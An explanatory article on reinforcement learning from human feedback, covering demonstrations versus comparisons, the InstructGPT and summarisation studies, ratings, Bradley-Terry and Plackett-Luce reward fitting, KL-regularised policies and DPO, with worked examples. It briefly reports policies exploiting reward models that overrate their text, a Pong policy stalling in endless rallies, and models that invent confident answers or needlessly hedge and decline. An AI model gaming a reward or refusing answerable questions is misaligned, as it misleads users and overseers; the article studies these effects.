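# Training reinforcement learning on human rankings, and turning demonstrations into preference signals

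## Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It usually follows a simpler step, in which the system learns to imitate demonstrations by people. Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have gone through both. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) traces RLHF to problems where the goal is hard to specify. People can often recognise a helpful answer without being able to write a formula for helpfulness.

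Suppose an editor is helping to train a language model to summarise news articles. The editor can read an article and write a summary. The article and summary together form a *demonstration*, an example of the desired behaviour from a person or another expert. Alternatively, the editor can read the article and pick the better of two summaries the model has written. That choice is a *comparison*. It contains none of the editor's own writing, and the chosen summary may still be bad. Lambert, in the same book's chapter on preference data, stresses that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative. A model can learn from a well-labelled pair even if both responses are wrong.

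A language model needs this kind of input because pretraining, the first stage, teaches it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, which is not the same as doing what a user wants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida and a treaty on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

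Demonstrations and comparisons address the mismatch differently. Training on the editor's summaries teaches the model to reproduce good behaviour without stating what makes it good. RLHF uses the editor's choices to estimate the standard behind them, then trains the model to meet it. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this assumes the standard can be expressed as a numerical score and that a neural network can approximate that score.

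### Policies, responses and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which was used for games and robots long before chatbots. A system in some state takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. In Lambert's toy example of a thermostat, the state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions produced by following the policy.

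Chaudhari and colleagues describe how a language model fits this scheme. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Meta's LLaMA models), and the policy is the model itself. A finished *response* therefore corresponds to a trajectory. Given a prompt $x$, the policy produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ and receives the reward $r(x, y)$. In the editor's case, $x$ is the article with an instruction to summarise it, and $y$ is a summary.

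Summarization does not fit this framework exactly. A thermostat's action changes the temperature it measures next, but a summary does not affect which article comes next, so one prompt and one response usually count as a complete episode. The reward is normally given once for the whole response, not for each token. More importantly, the reward comes from a different source. An engineer can write the thermostat's rule in a line of code, but nobody can do that for a good summary, so RLHF uses a *reward model*, a network fitted to human judgements that scores any response.

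### What each kind of human input trains

Training a language model on demonstrations is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model receives the article and learns to give high probability to each token of the editor's summary, given the tokens before it. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that trainers ignore the model's predictions of the prompt, so that it learns to write summaries and not articles. Researchers in robotics and games call the same practice behaviour cloning. SFT works on one token at a time and shows the model only text to copy, so it cannot mark a summary as one to avoid.

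A comparison records which of two answers a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several chatbots. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that this was true at its last update, and advises checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record does not show whether the name or the advice led to that preference, and a reward model has to infer this from many such pairs.

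If the editor puts four summaries in order from best to worst, the resulting *ranking* implies a comparison for each of the six possible pairs. Labellers often also record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models. Anthropic, like others, dropped much of this detail before training and kept only which response was preferred. A rating instead scores a single response on its own, say from 1 to 5. Developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary information.

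To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network on comparisons until it tends to score the preferred response above the rejected one. Only the difference between two scores matters, because adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted preferences. The Bradley-Terry model is the standard formula for converting this difference into the probability of preferring one response to the other.

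It also matters whose summaries the editor compares. Models differ in how they write, so a reward model trained only on another system's summaries may misjudge the ones that come up in training. Strictly, data is *on-policy* if it is sampled from the current policy, though Lambert notes that people who collect preferences use the term more loosely for responses from the current family of models. He cites research in favour of on-policy data but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

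### The usual training sequence

In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a model it had trained to follow instructions. Its training set the standard order of demonstrations first, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning.

| Stage | What it consumes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A pretrained model; prompts with demonstrated responses | A policy that answers in the right form |
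| Collecting comparisons | Prompts; two or more responses to each, usually from that policy; human judgements | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses |
| Fitting the reward model | Those pairs; usually a copy of the fine-tuned model | A network that scores any response |
| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned policy; the reward model; prompts without answers | The final policy |

SFT comes before the comparisons because a pretrained model that rambles past the end of its answer gives the editor little worth comparing. SFT turns it into a model that at least produces summaries. In the last stage, the policy writes summaries of new articles, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. Direct human labelling is needed only for the demonstrations and comparisons, since the reward model can score as many new responses as the trainers choose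 to sample. But the score is only an estimate of what the editor wants, and a policy optimised hard enough can produce text that the reward model overrates, as Liu and colleagues warn. Trainers therefore commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model.

By Lambert's account, the InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and a final stage on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024 with its full recipe, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other language models, then about a million on-policy comparisons, and finally reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The Chinese company DeepSeek ordered the stages differently for its reasoning model R1. It ran large-scale reinforcement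 learning on checkable problems, returned to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and used reward models for general preferences at the end.

Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and then teach a single model to match them all. Other developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the policy directly on the comparisons. The four stages in the table are still the clearest way to see what each ingredient does, but they no longer describe how developers make a leading model from start to finish.

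### Where the method came from

In the standard sequence, demonstrations serve only for imitation. An older line of research, *inverse reinforcement learning*, tries to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. If every summary by the editor opens with the main event and leaves out the reporter's asides, an algorithm might infer that the editor values opening with the main event and dislikes asides, and could then score summaries the editor never wrote. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write that such methods usually assume the demonstrator behaves optimally under the true reward. Even if that is true, more than one reward fits the behaviour. For example, a reward that gives every action the same value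 makes any behaviour optimal, including the editor's, and so explains nothing. Established methods settle on one reward by assuming a probability model of how demonstrators act, while Kim and colleagues keep the whole set of rewards that fit and narrow it by adding demonstrators of known, imperfect quality. The ambiguity is a serious obstacle, but it is still reasonable to try to convert old demonstrations into new training signals, because a demonstration is evidence about a reward as well as a text to copy.

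Learning from people's judgements has a separate history. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone described in 2009, a person watched an agent act and scored its behaviour. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaced numerical scores with qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the origin of modern RLHF to this work.

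In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended preference-based learning to deep neural networks, training policies for Atari games and simulated robots on human comparisons of short behaviour clips. Most accounts of RLHF start with their paper, although Kaufmann and colleagues observe that it uses the term "preference-based reinforcement learning". The name RLHF caught on around 2021 and 2022. The term has since widened to include corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language, and some authors treat preference-based learning as one branch of it.

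*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* extended RLHF to language models in 2019. According to Lambert, it already had most of the components used today, including the learned reward model and the KL penalty, though its tasks were modest. Over the next three years, researchers applied the method to summarizing posts and whole books, answering questions with a web browser, dialogue, and, with InstructGPT, following instructions in general. OpenAI announced ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and said it had used InstructGPT's methods with slight changes in how it collected the data. Interest in RLHF grew rapidly after that.

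### Human comparisons in 2026

Some tasks now have a cheaper source of reward than human judgement. For much of mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer or run the code, and the result becomes the reward. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It does not help much with the editor's summaries, since no program can certify that a summary is good. For such tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics (written criteria for grading a response) as the two dominant forms of supervision. Some studies report that policies trained on rubrics follow instructions better than those trained on preferences. There is little evidence for expert work, because very few datasets contain both kinds of judgement from the same experts on the same tasks.

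An AI judge can also replace the editor in picking the better of two summaries. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a judgement from a strong model. People are inconsistent, but their errors lean less in any one direction, so the data gives a reliable signal after enough careful filtering. An AI judge is consistent but biased, and training can pass its bias on to the policy. One compromise in the research literature is to send the difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model.

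AI models have replaced people more completely in writing demonstrations than in judging responses. Lambert thinks text from strong models has largely displaced human-written demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, because most human writers cannot match its quality at scale. It is less clear whether AI can replace human preference data. Academic studies tend to find AI comparisons about as good as human ones, while frontier companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. That last claim is Lambert's reading of the industry as an insider who has built RLHF teams and released many models, and it is hard to check from outside. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also describes most model providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and criticizes how little they disclose about it.

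Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers the company engages through data platforms, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. So at least one leading developer was still paying people to choose between responses in mid-2026, though the statement includes neither quantities nor the weight those choices carry relative to other signals.

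Robotics still uses comparisons in close to their 2017 form. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes people watching two stretches of robot behaviour and saying which is better. Some researchers fit reward models to these verdicts and use those models to train policies. RoboArena, a project for evaluating robots, pools the verdicts only to rank finished policies. Its judges don't know which policy is which.

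## Choosing between rankings and demonstrations

The case for comparisons is clearest with simulated robots, because some have bodies that no person could control well enough to demonstrate anything. The choice is harder in most tasks. An editor helping to train a summariser, for example, can write summaries as well as judge them, but has limited time to divide between the two. Researchers have given several reasons to spend that time on judging, though some are better supported than others.

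### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips without demonstrating one or writing a reward function for one. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The same method trained a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a policy in the racing game Enduro to stay level with the other cars with about 1,300.

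The researchers gave the feedback for these stunts themselves and judged the results by eye. To measure performance, they also trained policies on standard tasks with a known reward, which they hid during training and used only for scoring. Contractors made most of the comparisons for these tasks, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

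On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons came close to reinforcement learning on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In Enduro, a policy that explores at random seldom overtakes other cars, so it learns little from the game's score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the score. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

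Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single training run. The study compared them with reinforcement learning on the true reward and included no policy trained on demonstrations. It therefore shows that human judgements can be enough when people can't demonstrate the task, but not whether judgements or demonstrations work better when people can provide both.

The argument also assumes that people judge well, which takes work when the thing to judge is text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, recall an earlier project whose labellers liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. They responded by training their own labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and letting the weakest performers go. Even so, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a test set of comparisons, where coin flips would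 give 50%. Agreement reached about 95% when they talked the cases over. People may well judge better than they perform, but a quick verdict on a hard pair is still a noisy one. (It is a different claim, from learning theory, that a neural network finds judging easier to learn than producing.)

### Surpassing the demonstrator

A policy trained to score well on the editor's judgements might learn to write better summaries than the editor, whereas one trained to copy the editor isn't trained to surpass them. This is possible because the editor can recognise when a summary is better than any in the training set. Two OpenAI studies made this case for language models and did much to persuade developers to adopt RLHF.

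Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a filtered dataset of 123,169 posts with summaries by their writers. They fine-tuned models on these demonstrations, collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, and trained policies against the resulting reward model. Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained on the demonstrations alone. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human ones about 65% of the time.

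The feedback-trained model did beat the demonstrations, but the demonstrations were not very good. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to only 23% of the Reddit writers' summaries, compared with 45% of those from the larger feedback-trained model. An editor's summaries would be harder to beat than those of hurried forum writers. In the same study, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary in the dataset. Imitation can also beat demonstrations this weak. Stiennon and colleagues note that T5, a model trained only on the news summaries, surpassed those summaries when it stuck closely to its most probable words, a setting that tends to filter out one-off human errors.

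A bigger problem with using the result to compare the two kinds of feedback is that the feedback-trained models had everything the supervised ones had, plus tens of thousands of comparisons that took thousands of labeller hours. In a fair test, labellers would have spent the same number of hours writing high-quality demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they could not afford such a test.

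In the second study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the model's responses. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, so it could yield up to 36 comparisons. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

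Those numbers combine the effects of the demonstrations and the rankings. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons with a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations, which is a better guide to what the rankings add. That is a large margin, though InstructGPT again had extra human data.

The judges also came from the same pool of labellers whose preferences had shaped the reward model. To check for overfitting, Ouyang and colleagues brought in labellers who had produced no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the new labellers came from the same vendors, and a policy can still learn preferences that the whole workforce shares. InstructGPT, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that this hedging came from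 their instructions, which told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

Both studies are dated because they used models of the GPT-3 generation and demonstrations written by contractors or Reddit users. Strong models write most demonstrations today, so a policy trained only on demonstrations would be a much stronger baseline.

### Wrong answers and invented ones

Supervised fine-tuning minimises

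$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the demonstrated token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the editor's summary reads "The council rejected the plan", and the model gives "rejected" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that word is about 0.51 (the natural logarithm of 0.6, with the sign changed). It stays at 0.51 whether the model puts most of the remaining probability on "refused", which would be fine, or on "approved", which would be a disaster. A comparison between the two faulty versions would separate them at once.

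Stiennon and colleagues list this failure to distinguish serious errors from minor ones among the causes of the gap between imitating text and writing it well. Their measurements fit this explanation. When labellers compared pairs of summaries from a feedback-trained model, the probabilities a supervised model assigned to the summaries predicted their choices no better than chance, while the reward model was right 62% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their supervised models got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the training demonstrations, but further passes made people like the responses more.

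John Schulman of OpenAI made a more specific argument in a talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote it out at length. It concerns questions that require factual knowledge, such as the common causes of an illness, when the model has no source text to consult. If the model learned the relevant facts in pretraining, fine-tuning on a correct demonstration teaches it to use them. If it did not, it may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may learn a general habit of answering confidently without knowing the answer. The people writing demonstrations cannot see what the model knows, so they cannot avoid questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

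Feedback on the model's own answers discourages it from inventing things. Invented answers are sometimes right, but over many questions they score badly, so training pushes the model towards answers it can support. Goldberg considers the argument decisive and concludes that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning. He defines that term broadly to include any method that scores the model's own outputs, so the argument supports scoring outputs in general and does not favour comparisons or any particular training algorithm.

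Judges can reward "I don't know" only if the model sometimes writes it, so Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations of it. The size of the rewards matters too. With 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is right more than three times in four. With −1 for a wrong answer, the threshold falls to one in two. A ranking records the order (correct, then abstaining, then wrong) but not the distances, which the reward model has to infer from how consistently people choose. Judges also need to know which answers are true, because an editor who cannot check two answers may well pick a made-up answer that sounds more confident.

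The InstructGPT results are encouraging but inconclusive. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and rankings, so this comparison again doesn't separate their effects. It also tests how the model uses information in the prompt, while Schulman's argument is about what the model remembers.

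The argument is, if anything, more relevant now that so many demonstrations come from other models. Goldberg warned in 2023 that a model copying a stronger one learns to state facts it does not have, and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the stronger model declined them.

### Mistakes the expert never makes

A good driver rarely drifts off the road, so recordings of good driving rarely show how to get back on it. A policy that imitates these recordings drifts a little, reaches a position that isn't in them, and drifts further. If it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and one error can make every later step bad, the expected number of bad steps can grow like $\varepsilon T^2$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is on the order of 10 bad steps, compared with an average of 0.1 for a policy that could always recover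 immediately.

Drifting away from the demonstrations does less harm in text generation than in driving. One clumsy sentence doesn't ruin a summary, and a model pretrained on much of the internet has seen many clumsy sentences followed by better ones. Drift can still occur, because fine-tuning on demonstrations shows the model only the expert's words, while in use it continues from its own. The best-known symptom is looping, in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely, though researchers disagree about the cause. Stiennon and colleagues expect the problem to matter most for long outputs. Their own summaries were under 48 tokens, so drift probably explains little of their result. A language model that takes hundreds of dependent actions, such as editing files and running commands, is closer to the driving case.

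Comparisons help here only if they cover what the policy currently does. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of them at the start of training, the reward model missed part of what mattered. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and repeated the same rally over and over. New demonstrations can help just as much if an instructor lets the learner act and shows the right move from wherever it ends up, which reduces the growth in errors from $T^2$ to $T$. Feedback on the situations the policy reaches is what protects it, and comparisons are a convenient way to get that feedback.

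### Comparisons or scores

Someone who chooses judgements over demonstrations can ask people for scores or comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare consistently much more easily than they could score consistently. They also tested both methods with simulated judges who never erred, so the results don't show which is easier for people. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on exact scores, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

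In a later study, *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 20 people each train a simulated robot in two half-hour sessions, held in random order. In one session they rated single clips as good or bad, and in the other they chose between two clips. They made about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding and more discouraging. Policies trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants were evenly split on which method they preferred.

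This is decent evidence that the usual claim is too simple, but the test favored ratings. Participants rated clips as good or bad, which is about the easiest scale there is, and a harder one might have slowed them down. Each comparison also required watching two clips, so at 8.7 comparisons a minute, participants watched more than 17 clips a minute, against 14 when rating. The clearest advantage for ratings came from the later analysis of the three most successful participants per task, which is a weak basis for a general claim.

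Comparisons and ratings each lose some information. A person comparing two terrible clips cannot say that both are terrible, or how much worse one is. Ratings can't separate two clips that both deserve "good", and the rater may grow stricter or more tired as the session goes on. Finer scales help up to a point. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, three to seven categories worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest using ratings early, to establish roughly what is good, and comparisons later, to make finer distinctions.

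A 2026 follow-up, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor), strengthens the case for ratings without settling it. Its method takes one clip from each rating category, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the reward model where that ranking departs from the order of the categories. People give ratings, but the training uses only the ranking they imply. In a study with human raters on two robotics tasks, participants reported a low workload, and the method beat the 2024 one despite large differences between raters. On six simulated tasks, it matched or outperformed methods that learn from comparisons. However, the labels for those six tasks came from programs with access to the true reward, so they didn't reflect human fatigue or changing standards. Each comparison of two clips also counted as one label towards the labelling limit, the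 same as a rating of a single clip.

When people rate text, the format may change what they judge. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, first one at a time and then in pairs. The two sets of scores ranked the responses differently in 58% of 500 cases. The researchers attribute this to people attending to different qualities when they see two responses side by side. If that is right, the two formats don't measure the same preference, and a developer should choose the one closer to how people will use the system.

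### What demonstrations do better

Comparisons plausibly take less human effort than demonstrations when the task is controlling a robot that nobody can operate, but this is less obvious when the demonstrator is an editor who writes quickly. Many papers treat comparisons as the option that takes less effort, and *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, credits them with drastically reducing it.

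A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so the backflip drew on at most about 900 bits from an hour's work. If the editor writes twelve 40-token summaries in an hour, and each token carries two bits the model could not have predicted, the summaries carry 960 bits. A faster writer or a less familiar style would raise that figure. But many of those bits record a choice between synonyms, which rarely matters. Demonstrations give more useful information per hour when the exact form of the answer matters, as it does for a house style or an unfamiliar file format.

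Demonstrations also help where trial and error would find nothing. Comparisons can only rank what the policy already does. If success takes 20 correct moves in a row with four options at each, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, and the judges will never see a success to prefer. Judges can sometimes get round this by rewarding partial progress, as they did in Enduro, but they must be able to recognise that progress in a clip of a second or two. The 2019 survey describes an Atari study that started the policy on demonstrations and refined it with comparisons.

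Finally, demonstrations need no working policy, which is why the usual sequence starts with them. Both OpenAI studies followed that order, so the language-model evidence only supports adding comparisons to demonstrations. The extra stage also takes computing power. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train their largest model on demonstrations and 60 for the reinforcement-learning version. (One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at a million billion operations a second.) Both are small beside the 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, but the difference between them would matter to a team without a large budget.

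### Matching the feedback to the task

Most projects can use both rankings and demonstrations, so the more practical decision is which to collect first and what would justify paying for more.

| Feature of the task | Feedback to start with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise success but cannot perform the task | Comparisons | There is nothing to imitate |
| Experts perform well, and the model does not yet answer in the right form | Demonstrations | The model's attempts are not worth comparing |
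| Success needs a long sequence that chance will not find | Demonstrations, then comparisons | Judges can only reward what the policy reaches |
| Existing demonstrations are mediocre, but judges are reliable | Comparisons, on top of the demonstrations | Copying would reproduce the faults |
| Questions may go beyond what the model knows | Judgements of its own answers, by people who can check them | Copied answers can teach invention |
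| Early mistakes change everything that follows | Comparisons or corrections on the current policy's behaviour | Expert examples leave out the policy's mistakes |
| Attempts range from hopeless to good | Ratings | A comparison cannot mark both attempts as bad |
| Attempts are all acceptable and differ in small ways | Comparisons | Ratings put them in the same category |
| Judges cannot tell which attempt is better | Expert demonstrations, or an automatic check if one exists | Unreliable verdicts train an unreliable reward model |

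## Fitting a reward to rankings and training the policy

Developers must turn a human ranking, such as an editor's ranking of summaries, into a numerical signal before they can use it to train a policy. They usually split the ranking into pairs, fit a reward model to the pairs and train the policy on the model's scores, though some methods change or skip a step.

### From a ranking to pairs

Suppose the policy writes three summaries, A, B and C, of one article. They differ because the policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The editor ranks A first, B second and C last. This ranking gives three comparisons: A over B, A over C, and B over C.

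A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, because pairing each response with the $K-1$ others counts every pair twice. InstructGPT's longest rankings had nine responses, so each gave 36 pairs.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are not independent evidence. If the editor ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. If the editor misreads A, the mistake can corrupt every pair that includes A. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no answers could carry 36 bits of information, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits.

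When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, a response could appear in as many as eight pairs, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. This also saved computation, because the reward model could score each of nine responses once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs.

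### Fitting the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model says how likely people are to prefer one response to another, given the rewards of both:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

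$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of each pair and $y_l$ the loser. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a reward of 1.2, B 0.4 and C −0.5.

| Comparison | Difference in reward | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| A over C | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The losses add up to about 0.88. Ouyang and colleagues divide by the number of pairs, which gives 0.29 here and stops long rankings from outweighing short ones. The next training step raises A's reward and lowers C's by similar amounts. B's reward hardly changes because the effects of ranking above C and below A almost cancel out.

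It is also possible to fit the whole ranking at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For the editor's ranking, A comes first with probability 0.61, and B then beats C with probability 0.71. Their product is about 0.44, which gives a loss of 0.83. Multiplying the three probabilities in the table instead gives 0.41. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, so it assigns about 15% of the probability to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

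Adding the same number to every reward changes none of this. With 10 added, the rewards become 11.2, 10.4 and 9.5, and the differences are still 0.8, 1.7 and 0.9. In the Plackett-Luce formula, adding 10 multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by $e^{10}$, which cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the added number can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and comparing summaries of the same article cannot establish whether a summary of one article is better than a summary of another. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

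### Training the policy

The policy could now simply learn to write whatever scores highest. The usual objective restrains it with a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The best policy has an exact formula:

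$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. So the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

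Suppose the reference policy writes A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Summary | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11.02 | 2.20 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The products add up to $Z = 3.43$, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.29 to 0.89. Always writing A would give a reward of 1.2, but subtracting the penalty of 0.80 would leave 0.40. The mixture has 0.62 left after its penalty. A lower $\beta$ allows a bigger change, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of A is above 99.9%.

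Real text has too many possible summaries to list, so we can't calculate $Z$. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to approach the optimum. PPO samples responses, raises the probability of those that did better than expected, and limits how far the policy moves at each update. They applied the KL penalty at every token, with $\beta = 0.02$. They also mixed in some pretraining text because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several public language benchmarks.

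### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. If a reward determines the best policy, then the best policy also reveals the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

For A, the first term is $0.5 \times \log(0.643/0.2) = 0.58$ and the second is 0.62, which add up to the original 1.2. The second term is the unknown one, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only differences. It therefore cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is an implicit reward for each response:

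$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Using it in the cross-entropy loss instead of a reward model's score gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every predicted preference is one half and the total loss over the three comparisons is 2.08. When the policy reaches the probabilities in the table above, the loss is 0.88, the same as for the reward model.

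Each DPO update makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, and the update is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method that made winners more probable and losers less probable without this weighting, their model answered Reddit posts with long strings of the word "when".

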